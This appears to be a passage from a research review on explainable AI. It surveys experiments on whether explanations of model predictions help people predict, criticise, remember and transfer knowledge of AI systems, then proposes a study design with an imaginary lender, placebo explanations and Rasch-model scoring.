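*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared people who could see how a model worked with people who couldn't. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The predicted prices were the same for everyone, except for one unusual apartment, so only the presentation differed.

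In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would give, saw its price, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's prices best. The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. Its formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms got $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who could see the formula corrected this overpricing less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

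Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The formula may have taken up so much attention that people didn't notice the strange layout. People may also have stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's price. Those who knew the formula correctly guessed that the model would give a high price. Those who didn't know it guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd number of bathrooms. They were wrong about the model, but their own final estimates of the price were more sensible.

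The later experiments favour the first explanation. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's price, but people who saw the formula still corrected less, so guessing can't have been the whole cause. When a message pointed out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, everyone corrected more and the formula made no significant difference.

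Departing from the model's predictions only sometimes helped. On ordinary apartments, people's estimates were on average further from the true price than the model's. Correcting the model needlessly is much like raising a false alarm. If the researchers had scored only the strange apartments, someone who distrusted every prediction would have done very well.

### Planted errors in a language model's reasoning

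In experiments with language models, the fault may be in the explanation. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. The solutions came from a set of 500, of which 450 contained a planted error, such as a miscalculation, missing step or wrong unit. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The correct answer is 50 square feet, but a solution that treated each tile as a foot wide would give 200. Each participant judged ten solutions and had to identify the faulty step in any they thought were wrong.

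| Format of the reasoning | Errors detected | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in highlighted steps | 80.6% | About 60 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | About 60 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

A clearer layout therefore added between 7 and 12 percentage points. The experiment can't show what the reasoning added, because nobody judged answers without it. It also provides little evidence about false alarms, because if each person's ten solutions reflected the whole set, only one was correct. Someone who called every solution wrong would then usually have been right, though they would still have had to find the faulty steps.

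More importantly, the researchers had planted the errors in the text, not in the model. Finding them all would have shown that a participant could check arithmetic, but not that they knew when or why the model tends to go wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked nine experienced users for the root causes of errors as well as the faulty steps, which comes closer to critique. However, this survey was meant to guide the design of a tool and did not test whether explanations help.

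*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes a system that lets users correct faults they find in a model's reasoning. When a user corrects a single step, the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the rest. People rated the system as more useful and easier to use than ordinary written reasoning, but these ratings don't establish that they found more errors. Users who correct one solution also may not learn how to prevent the next mistake.

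### Whether people who predict well also criticise well

In the husky and wolf example, people who can predict what the classifier will do also seem able to see what is wrong with it. Someone who realises that it relies on snow can predict that it will label a husky on snow as a wolf, and can see that snow is a bad way to recognise wolves. Colin and colleagues' prediction test, also described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), used a similarly biased classifier with 242 people, and the better heat maps made their predictions much more accurate.

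In the apartment experiments, the simple formula helped people predict the model's output but not correct its mistakes. Rejecting the inflated price only required knowing about apartments, specifically that a third bathroom doesn't add $350,000 to a one-bedroom. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people predicted the AI equally well with either of two kinds of explanation, but they were much better at rejecting its errors with one kind than with the other.

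Knowing how a system works may be more useful for finding faults in advance than for judging individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's formula, saw how much it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed apartments to expose this weakness. Some participants saw the same formula, but their task was to price apartments one at a time. If the task had been to invent an apartment that the model would misprice, they would probably have done better than participants who hadn't seen the formula, though the experiments didn't test this.

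Participants who had seen BERT's word list could shift its verdicts by editing the text, but they were no better at predicting them. Testing only prediction would have missed what they had learned, though their success at editing could have made their understanding seem deeper than it was if nothing else had been tested.

### Knowing what the system should do

People can't call something a fault unless they have some idea of what the system should do instead. The user who knew the postcode rule but saw nothing wrong with it lacked such a standard, and perhaps the data scientists who accepted the rise at age 38 did too. The chart correctly showed that the model treated 38-year-olds differently, but they could only know from general knowledge about careers that real incomes don't jump at one age and fall back at the next.

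In other cases, the right standard is less obvious. One of Arora and colleagues' explanations highlighted "My" and "family" as signs of a fake review. The researchers suggest that people who write fake reviews might mention their families because they have no details of the hotel to offer, so a reason that looks silly may be sound. The highlighting doesn't show whether the model has found a real clue or an accident of its training data, because that depends on how people write fake reviews. Adebayo and colleagues likewise say that deciding whether a signal is misleading ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

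People seem to recognise that they need outside information. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowdworkers checked facts with the help of an AI system. Each saw an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or only a number for the uncertainty. All could open the documents the system had used, and they overwhelmingly named these as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use the explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less were more likely to use the documents. These are mostly reports of what people found useful, so they don't show that reading the documents made anyone better at catching errors.

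Even an expert with the right documents can't criticise a reason that the explanation leaves out. Mayne and colleagues call it a "critical omission" when a language model's explanation doesn't mention a feature that demonstrably affected its decision. The reasons it does include may all be acceptable, so someone can discover the missing one only by changing that feature and seeing whether the decision changes too.

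## Whether the learning lasts and carries over

Most experiments test people's understanding of an AI system within minutes of showing them explanations. Outside experiments, people may need that understanding much later. A rejected loan applicant might reapply next year without the explanation, either to a different lender or to the same lender with a new formula. The delay, the missing explanation, the change of lender and the change of formula each need a separate test.

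| What changes | Example with the imaginary lender |
|---|---|
| The explanation disappears | The applicant predicts decisions without the explanation on the screen. |
| Time passes | The applicant does the same a month later. |
| The subject changes | The applicant predicts the decisions of the lender's mortgage system, which weighs income and debt differently. |
| The system changes | The lender starts deducting six points for each late payment instead of four. |

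Someone can pass one of these tests and fail another. An applicant who remembers the four-point deduction for years will do very well on a test of retention, but will predict some decisions wrongly once the lender changes that deduction.

### After the explanation disappears

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, asked 607 laypeople to play the part of investors. In each round, the investor had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as how competitive, patient and agreeable the person was. Lending the money doubled it if the borrower repaid and lost it if the borrower didn't. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether they would repay. The experiment had three stages:

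1. Investors made decisions about ten borrowers without help.
2. They made decisions about 20 new borrowers, with an AI's prediction of whether each would repay. One group also saw LIME explanations, in which bars showed how much each trait had raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment.
3. They saw the ten borrowers from the first stage again, in a new order and without help.

Participants got no feedback during the study on which of their decisions were right. The researchers used the pattern of decisions to estimate how much weight people gave each trait and how much the explanations changed that weight.

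| Trait | What the explanations showed | Change in weight with explanations visible | Change in weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Clearly lowers the chance of repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Clearly raises it | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Hardly matters | −45% | Not significant |

People had suspected from the start that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely, and they kept these lessons after the explanations were removed. They had also relied on agreeableness more than on any other trait, but they relied on it less while the explanations contradicted them, then returned to their old habit. People who saw only the AI's predictions relied less on some traits, including agreeableness and patience, while they had this help, but afterwards showed no significant change in how much they relied on any trait.

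The lessons that lasted made people's decisions worse. Both groups started out making the more profitable choice just over 60% of the time, but in the final stage those who had seen explanations did so 56.5% of the time, against 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. The explanations correctly showed that competitiveness counted against a borrower, but the AI still predicted that many highly competitive borrowers would repay because of their other traits. People who had seen the explanations overruled 46.5% of these favourable predictions, compared with 21.2% in the other group, and they remained too wary of competitive borrowers after the help ended. Participants in Arora and colleagues' study of hotel reviews may have had a similar problem, as they seemed to learn which words mattered but not how the model combined them.

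Here, people learned about the task from the AI. Bauer and colleagues use "mental model" to mean beliefs about what makes borrowers repay, and participants did not have to predict the AI's output. An investor who went back to trusting agreeable borrowers may have disagreed with the AI while still remembering that it ignored this trait.

It is also hard to draw a general rule from three traits. The explanations clearly contradicted people's beliefs only about agreeableness, which they showed had almost no effect. People may forget a very short bar more easily than a long one, whatever they believed beforehand.

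A second study tested the role of prior beliefs more directly. In it, 153 experts from the German property industry estimated the price per square metre of apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green party voters in the district. Before and after a middle stage, the experts stated how many euros they thought each feature added or subtracted. In that stage, some had no help, some saw an AI's price estimates, and some also saw SHAP values for the three features.

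Experts who saw SHAP values changed their beliefs by an average of €299, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups. The researchers describe the later belief as a mixture:

later belief = *a* × earlier belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

If *a* is 0.75, an expert who thought a balcony added €200 and then saw explanations that put it at €600 would revise the estimate to €300. The SHAP group shifted about 25 percentage points more weight from their earlier beliefs to the explanations than the other groups did.

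Experts' beliefs shifted more when the explanation agreed with them about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. With agreement, a €100 difference in the SHAP value was associated with a difference of about €47 in the expert's later belief, compared with about €30 with disagreement. The gap was wider for beliefs experts held with high confidence, at €45 with agreement and €15 with disagreement. For less confident beliefs, agreement made no significant difference.

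Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because a rational learner would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with what they already believed. That standard seems too strict if people don't know how reliable the AI is. An experienced real estate agent who reads that balconies lower prices has some reason to doubt the AI. Either way, explanations have the least effect on the beliefs people are surest of, including wrong ones.

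### Explanations that people can remember

To learn about the system itself, people have to remember what the explanation said about it. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tried to make this easier. Their AI predicted house prices from the number of bathrooms, the living area, a grade and the age of the house. As in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, the explanations gave a weight for each feature. The researchers compared four versions:

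- **Global.** One set of weights covered all houses.
- **Local.** Each house came with its own weights, which applied only to similar houses.
- **Subglobal.** There were two separate sets of weights, for houses below and above 2,500 square feet.
- **Incremental.** One set covered the smaller houses, and a second column showed only what to add for larger ones.

In the incremental version, the rule for larger houses was

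weight for large houses = weight for small houses + change

The method kept as many changes as possible at zero so that people had less to remember. In one example, an extra 1,000 square feet added $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one.

Each of the 160 participants saw 30 houses. For each one, they predicted the AI's price with the explanation hidden, predicted it again with the explanation visible, and then saw the AI's answer. The table gives the average error. The average house cost about $590,000.

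| Explanation | Error with explanation visible | Error with explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $145,100 | $270,100 |
| Average of the other three | $66,000 | $172,600 |

Hiding the explanation added more than $100,000 to the average error in both rows. Part of this increase is leakage, because the visible explanation included its own estimate of the AI's price. With the explanation hidden, global weights still led to the largest errors, probably because a single set of weights matched the AI poorly.

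Bo and colleagues conclude that local explanations supported understanding only while people could see them. This holds mainly for the larger houses, where people who had seen subglobal or incremental explanations came about $105,000 closer to the AI's price than those who had seen local ones. Over all houses, the three groups did about equally well from memory. When participants had to type in the weights at the end, most of their answers were about equally accurate whichever explanations they had seen. The incremental group was clearly better than the global and local groups only at recalling the constant that the formula adds to every price.

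The researchers call the ability to predict without the explanation "sustained understanding", but they tested it only a page or two after people had seen an explanation for the previous house. No group went without explanations, so people could have learned some of what they knew from seeing the AI's price 30 times. The participants were also unusually good at reading explanations of this kind, since another 336 people had failed the screening questions. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the learning time was brief and leave longer studies to future research.

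### After five days

Few studies have tested what people know about an AI system days after they stopped seeing explanations. The main exception is the 2012 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with an internet radio service. Its 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one had any background in computer science. Everyone had a lesson on using the service, and 30 people had an extra 15 minutes on how it chose songs. For example, everyone learned that they could steer a station with descriptive words, but only those 30 learned that these words came from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages.

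Participants took a test straight after the lesson. They then used the service at home, where they had agreed to listen for at least two hours and create at least three stations, and took the same test again on day 5. Each of the six questions described a goal, such as getting more music by artists similar to the Beatles, and offered four actions that might achieve it. People chose one and said how many of the others they could rule out, which gave a confidence rating from 1 to 4. The soundness of their mental model was

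soundness = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The score runs from −24, for someone who is completely confident and always wrong, to +24, for someone who is completely confident and always right. Someone with four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong ones at confidence 2 would score 12 − 4 = 8. A hesitant person who got all six right at confidence 1 would score only 6, so the researchers repeated the analysis without confidence. The results were nearly identical.

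The taught group scored significantly higher on both day 1 (*p* = 0.004) and day 5 (*p* < 0.001), and neither group's average changed significantly in between. Fifteen minutes of teaching therefore gave people an advantage that lasted at least five days, and the other group did not catch up after several days of using the service.

The untaught group became more confident. After listing how they thought the service made its choices, participants rated how sure they were that their statements were accurate, on a scale from 1 to 7.

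| Group | Confidence on day 1 | Confidence on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Taught how the service worked | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Taught only how to use it | 4.5 | 5.25 |

By day 5, the group that had been taught knew significantly more than the group that had learned from experience, but the two were about equally confident. Judged by self-ratings alone, experience would have seemed as good as teaching.

Neither the lesson nor people's final score for soundness of understanding predicted how satisfied they were with their playlists. The final score also had little to do with whether they thought their adjustments had been worth the effort. But people whose scores rose more from day 1 to day 5 tended to make better adjustments.

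| Measure | Link with improvement |
|---|---|
| Feeling that the effort of adjusting was worth the result | Positive (*p* = 0.041), explaining 7% of the variation |
| Satisfaction with the playlists | Positive but uncertain (*p* = 0.053) |
| Number of adjustments and checks, taught group | Positive (*r* = 0.39) |
| Number of adjustments and checks, untaught group | None (*r* = 0.01) |
| Time spent listening and interacting | Negative (*r* = −0.27) |

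Kulesza and colleagues infer that people who refined an already sound mental model became better at adjusting the service. But people may instead have improved their understanding by adjusting the service and noticing what happened. The researchers reply that the untaught group should then have learned from its adjustments too. This is a fair point, but people might need some idea of how the service works before they can learn much from its reactions. The links are also weak, and "better adjustment" here mostly means that people felt their effort had paid off. Those feelings can't be checked against a correct answer, because taste in music doesn't have one.

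Two other features of the experiment limit what it shows about lasting knowledge. The test on day 5 repeated the questions from day 1. Nobody had learned which answers were right, but people could have repeated their earlier answers from memory without remembering how the service worked. Also, a person taught the lesson, using slides, demonstrations and hands-on practice, and the service itself didn't explain its choices. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge of an AI system can last, but not that people can gain lasting knowledge from the explanations that systems usually provide.

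### Better answers with help and worse ones without it

A longer study with an AI that argued its case had a less encouraging result. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for four weeks. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web for evidence and tried to talk them out of any wrong answer. Afterwards, they judged new items alone.

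The conversations improved people's judgments of the items they discussed by an average of 21%. But when people judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they missed more of the fakes. The researchers conclude that AI may help at first but weaken people's own ability in the long run.

The evidence that people failed to learn is stronger than the evidence that they got worse. Rani and colleagues also tested people alone at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, and found no significant change over the month. If the conversations had eroded people's skill, their performance on these tests should have fallen too. People may instead have been tired after the conversations, or slow to start thinking for themselves again.

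This study measured skill at a task, not knowledge of the chatbot, and the chatbot gave reasons for believing its answers without explaining how it had reached them. It still makes a useful contrast with the radio service, whose listeners had a general lesson about how something works and then practised applying it. The news readers got an argument for the right answer on each item, which they could accept without learning how to judge the next one. Gajos and Mamykina's participants also learned little when an explanation came with a recommendation, even though they were tested soon afterwards.

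### On a new subject

People can apply what they have learned to a new subject even when they shouldn't. After the property experts finished with Frankfurt and Cologne, Bauer and colleagues asked them to price one apartment, without any help, in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In the two western cities, the explanations had shown that a high share of Green voters added about €652 per square metre to the price and a low share subtracted about €613.

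| Help in the earlier stage | Average estimate, few Green voters | Average estimate, many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| AI's price only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| AI's price and SHAP values | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen the explanations priced the apartment in Chemnitz almost €3,000 higher in a district with many Green voters than in one with few. The explanations had shown a difference of less than €1,300, in cities with much higher prices. Most of the effect came from the experts who had changed their minds most about Green voters. Each expert priced only one apartment in Chemnitz, so these averages come from small groups, and the result for districts with many Green voters is only marginally significant. Overall, the experts' estimates were no more or less accurate than those of the other groups.

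The experts had carried a belief about apartments from one market to another. People can also carry a belief about one AI system to another, and Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, studied how to help them do this correctly. In their main example, one set of health data feeds two predictions, the risk of diabetes and the risk of heart disease. Someone who has learned the weights for diabetes needs to know which ones to keep. The researchers showed them how to convert each weight:

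weight for heart disease = scale × weight for diabetes

Body mass index had a scale of 1, meaning that it influenced predicted heart disease as much as predicted diabetes. Age had 1.6 times as much influence on predicted heart disease, and average blood sugar had about a fifth as much, in the opposite direction. Reusing the diabetes weight is therefore correct for body mass index but badly wrong for blood sugar, and people could not learn from an explanation of the diabetes predictions which weights still apply.

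In interviews with 16 students, those who received no explanation of the second prediction tended to overgeneralise from the first. One did mental arithmetic with the weights for the wrong disease. In a second set of interviews, the two systems predicted the same thing from partly different information, such as weight and height instead of body mass index. One student copied the old weights according to their position on the screen, even where the new system used a different feature in that position. Another copied them with adjustments of around 10%. Students who saw separate explanations of both systems found it a burden to memorise two lists of numbers.

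An experiment with 400 people then compared four conditions for the second prediction: no explanation, the old weights, the new weights, or the old weights with the scales. Some people worked with the two diseases and others with two sizes of particle in polluted air. The group that saw the scales did best on the second prediction and was also better at saying how much the importance of each factor had risen or fallen.

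The advantage was less consistent in a further experiment with 222 people, where the two systems used different features. People had to use a grid of numbers that converted one set of features into the other, instead of a list of scales. The grid helped with air pollution, but with health risks, people who saw it predicted no better than people who just saw the new weights. In the interviews, students of public administration and nursing had said they couldn't understand the grid.

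Wang and colleagues scored people on how well they predicted the output of the explanation's formula, which only approximates the AI. High scores show that people had learned the formula, but to predict the AI well, they would also have needed to know where the formula differs from it. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people can transfer knowledge unaided, because the successful groups had an explanation of how the two systems differed. People without that explanation tended to assume the systems were alike.

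The researchers expect their method to work only between related applications. They cite the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who concluded that learning transfers between activities to the extent that they share identical elements. Knowing how an AI prices houses won't help predict how another AI diagnoses disease. Like Bo and colleagues, they tested people in a single session and suggest a longer study that would give people time to learn how more than two systems are related.

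### When the system changes

Developers often retrain AI systems on new data, and a retrained system may give the same answers for different reasons. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) examined how people react to this. In the first experiment, people used an AI to help them judge whether mushrooms were poisonous. With each prediction, the AI named the two features that had contributed most to it. The first 15 mushrooms followed three repeating patterns. For example, the AI predicted "poisonous" when the cap was smooth and the gills were close together.

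The researchers then took the explanations away and asked one multiple-choice question about each pattern to test whether people had learned it. Participants had just seen 15 explanations chosen to make the patterns easy to notice, but only 98 of the 361 in the analysis answered all three questions correctly. This suggests that many people had little knowledge of the system to retain.

Next, the researchers told everyone that the AI was being updated. For the following 15 mushrooms, all participants saw the same predictions, which the old AI would also have made. Only the explanations differed between groups. In one group, the explanations included the same two features that the old AI would have named. In another, about half of the features were different, and in the third, almost all of them were.

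People tended to notice larger changes in the explanations, although the differences between the groups were small and uncertain. Those who had answered all three pattern questions correctly seemed to notice more. But new explanations had no clear effect on how often people followed the AI's advice or how much they said they trusted it.

Among the 98 people who knew all the patterns, those who thought the explanations had changed more were more likely to think the AI had become more accurate. They had no evidence for this, since they never found out which predictions were right. They may have assumed that an update is an improvement. For the group with about half the features changed, the researchers had produced the update by retraining the AI on a deliberately unrepresentative sample of mushrooms.

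A second experiment used loans, which people have stronger opinions about. For some participants, the explanations switched from features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as income and credit score. For others, the switch went the other way. People's stated trust and satisfaction rose or fell with how well the new explanations fitted their own ideas about lending. As in the first experiment, how often they took the AI's advice did not reliably change.

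Wang and Yin studied trust and did not test whether people had learned the new patterns. This would have been difficult to tell from people's predictions, because the old AI would have given the same answers to the second set of mushrooms. Someone who ignored the update could still have predicted every answer correctly. An outdated mental model can be detected only in cases where the two versions disagree. Wang and Yin cite an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues in which an updated AI made mistakes on cases that the old one had got right. People who worked with the updated AI made significantly worse decisions because they still relied on it where it used to be reliable.

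The example of the imaginary lender shows how easy such cases are to miss. Suppose the lender starts deducting six points for each late payment instead of four. An applicant with an income of €3,500, one late payment and €5,000 of debt now gets 24 points instead of 26, but is approved under both formulas. Someone who still believes in the old formula would be right about this applicant and most others, but wrong about one who earns €3,000, has one late payment and owes €6,000, because that applicant's score falls from 20 to 18 and the lender now refuses the loan.

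## Designing a test of depth and durability

No experiment has tested several abilities in the same people, with and without explanations, both immediately and weeks later. Kulesza and colleagues waited five days, but a person did the teaching. Mindlin and colleagues measured system knowledge in a single session. The study proposed here combines existing methods and uses an imaginary lender.

### A lender with a known fault

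The researchers write the lender's formula themselves, so they know the right answer to every question. The points for income, late payments and debt and the 20-point pass mark stay the same, but the lender now adds three points for an address in the north of the city and subtracts three for one in the south. In this made-up city, the address has no effect on repayment. Applicants repay if they have at least 20 points before the address adjustment.

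The lender therefore makes two kinds of mistake:

| Applicant | Points without address | Would repay? | Points with address | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, income €2,600, no late payments, debt €4,000 | 22 | Yes | 19 | Refuse |
| North, income €3,000, two late payments, debt €4,000 | 18 | No | 21 | Approve |

In the cases people learn from, most southern applicants have late payments and most northern ones don't, so people could easily conclude that the lender simply refuses late payers. Half of the test cases break this link, like the two in the table. On these cases, someone who guesses will get about half right, someone who knows the formula will get them all right, and someone who judges by late payments, or by who would repay, will get them all wrong. A score far below half therefore suggests a false belief, not just ignorance.

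Everyone reads the same page about who repays, so that they can recognise a fault. The page mentions addresses only in a list of details that don't matter, to avoid giving the fault away. The results for a formula this simple might not apply to a neural network, but written explanations of a neural network would be much harder to mark.

### Why some people get empty explanations

People who get explanations also have more to read, and may spend longer on each case or think more highly of the system. A placebo explanation has the same side effects but no useful content.

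Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested placebo explanations on 189 people. Participants chose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age according to an online calculator. One group saw nothing else. Another also read a placebo that restated the answer, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The third read an "actionable" explanation, for instance that people with long lifespans should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

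| Explanation | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (*p* = 0.0025), but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the difference in errors.

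The actionable group's advantage over people with no explanations was less certain (*p* = 0.073), although the group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. A placebo that distracts people can make real explanations look better than they are. In the same team's chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the placebo group had the highest scores in practice, but its average fell by 21% in the test. The proposed study therefore needs a group that sees the lender's decisions without any explanation. The control condition in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) included no AI predictions, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's advice.

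The Social Security experiment can't show whether people learned about the calculator or about pensions, because the calculator's answer was also the correct one. It also had no delay before testing people.

Another kind of placebo is an explanation written for a different case. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with language models as readers and found that the models' accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between real and mismatched explanations. Mismatched explanations have the right length and style, but in the test proposed here they would teach people parts of the formula, so its placebo says only that the lender applied its formula to the applicant's details and reached its decision. The real explanation is about as long but lists the points: 30 for income, minus 8 for late payments, minus 4 for debt, plus 3 for a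 northern address.

### Groups and timing

| Group | Explanation with each decision | Immediate test | Four-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | None | Yes | Yes |
| Placebo | Placebo | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Real | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation, delayed test only | Real | No | Yes |

The researchers assign people to groups at random. Everyone starts with a short pre-test, in which they guess the lender's decisions before seeing any. They then study 24 applications, predicting each decision before they see it. Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned from explanations that came as feedback on their own answers. Neither test includes explanations, which rules out leakage.

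Participants take the immediate test after ten minutes of an unrelated task. As *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) acknowledges, answers given just after an explanation disappears reflect both comprehension and short-term memory. Partly for this reason, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) calls the results of an immediate follow-up "carry over" rather than learning.

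A long delay before testing can make the results less useful. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors, measured only immediate gains and points out that AI tutors can become outdated before researchers can publish results on retention. This is less of a problem for a study of a fixed formula.

### How a first test can teach

An immediate test could make the explanations' effect seem more lasting than it would be without the test. Recalling something makes it easier to remember later, and *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* cites meta-analyses that put the average benefit at 0.50 to 0.61 standard deviations, which is more than the difference this study is designed to detect. The benefit tends to be larger when people get feedback and when they recall the answer successfully. People who learned more from the explanations would recall more in the immediate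 test, and might therefore benefit more from taking it.

This is why the fourth group does an unrelated task instead of the immediate test. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes how memory researchers usually have such a group restudy the material, to separate the effect of testing from that of seeing the material again. Here, either effect would distort the results. If the fourth group still does better after four weeks than the placebo group, which had the extra practice, the explanations are the likely reason.

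People can also learn from taking the pre-test. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) notes that attempting problems before instruction makes people pay closer attention to what follows. Everyone takes the pre-test, so it can't explain differences between groups, but participants may learn more than ordinary users would. To limit these effects, the researchers give no feedback on any test until the study ends.

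### Questions for each ability

| Ability | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say what the lender will decide | Share correct, separately for ordinary and unusual cases |
| What-if | Choose which of four changes would reverse a decision | Right or wrong |
| Explanation | Describe in writing how the lender decides | 0 to 2 points for each of four inputs |
| Intervention | Edit a refused application so that the lender approves it | Result of running the formula on the edited version |
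| Fault-finding | Say which of eight decisions are wrong, and why | Faults caught, false alarms and reasons |

The what-if format comes from *Verification Learning Theory*, which proposes questions that offer a choice of changes to a case. Only one would change the system's answer, and another alters the same feature without affecting the answer. For the southern applicant in the earlier table, moving north would reverse the refusal, but moving within the south would not. People's wrong choices also give clues to what they believe about the system.

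In the intervention task, people submit one edit and don't see the result, so they can't learn by trial and error during the test, unlike the participants in Arora and colleagues' study.

Half of the decisions in the fault-finding task are correct, so people can't do well by objecting to everything. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) used a task in which people picked the most accurate of three image classifiers that made the same decisions and differed only in their explanations. That task shows whether people can interpret explanations in front of them, so it wouldn't work here. To measure task knowledge, the test includes a few extra questions about who would repay.

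Two people who know the formula mark every written explanation, without knowing the writer's group or which test the explanation came from. They give one point for the direction of an input's effect and another for its size. "Late payments count against you" earns one point, and "a late payment counts against you as much as €4,000 of debt" earns both. Repeating a point earns nothing extra, and the markers count false statements separately. Participants do a nearest-neighbour task after they finish writing, so that its options can't influence their explanations.

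A language model could mark the answers faster, but Lukassen and colleagues list known biases of such graders, including a preference for longer texts. This preference could favour the explanation group if its members write longer answers.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The two tests use different cases, because people might otherwise repeat answers they remember. But if the second test is harder, lower scores could look like forgetting. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question along with each person's ability. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

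probability of a correct answer = *e*<sup>*θ* − *β*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*θ* − *β*</sup>)

where *θ* is the person's ability and *β* is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Suppose someone with an ability of 1.1 takes two tests of 20 questions. If every question on the first has a difficulty of 0, the expected score is 15. If every question on the second has a difficulty of 0.7, it is 12. The person has forgotten nothing.

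To estimate how hard the questions are, the researchers randomly split each group in half and give each half a different set first. Any consistent difference between the halves on the immediate test should then be due to the questions. Mindlin and colleagues used the same model but estimated difficulties separately for their first and last tests, which works for comparing groups but not for measuring how much someone has forgotten. Normalised change wouldn't measure forgetting either, because it treats both tests as equally hard.

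The adjustment isn't always worth the trouble. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) shows that when everyone answers the same questions, adding up the points orders people by ability under a wide range of these models. The Rasch model also doesn't account for guessing, so the approve-or-refuse questions need a version that does. The written explanations need one that accepts scores of 0, 1 and 2.

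### Why the scores stay separate

The Rasch model assumes that all the questions measure the same thing, as *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)* explains for a physics test. That assumption is doubtful here, since someone can predict a system well without noticing its faults. An average score would not distinguish a person who scores 80% on prediction and 20% on fault-finding from someone who scores 50% on both.

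A total score can also hide harm caused by explanations. In four of Lukassen and colleagues' five experiments, explanations had no significant effect on the language models' accuracy. In the fifth, where the models had to recognise predictions based on corrupted data, explanations cut their success rate from 30% to 15%.

Testing each ability's score separately raises the risk of a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is about 23%. The researchers therefore choose one main comparison in advance, between the what-if scores of the explanation and placebo groups after four weeks. They calculate a total score only if people who do well on one ability also tend to do well on the others.

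### How many people

The study should be able to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) recommends this as a default for psychology, partly because it is close to the average effect in two large replication projects. With a difference this size, a randomly chosen member of the better group has a 61% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen member of the other.

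For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the approximate number of people per group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98

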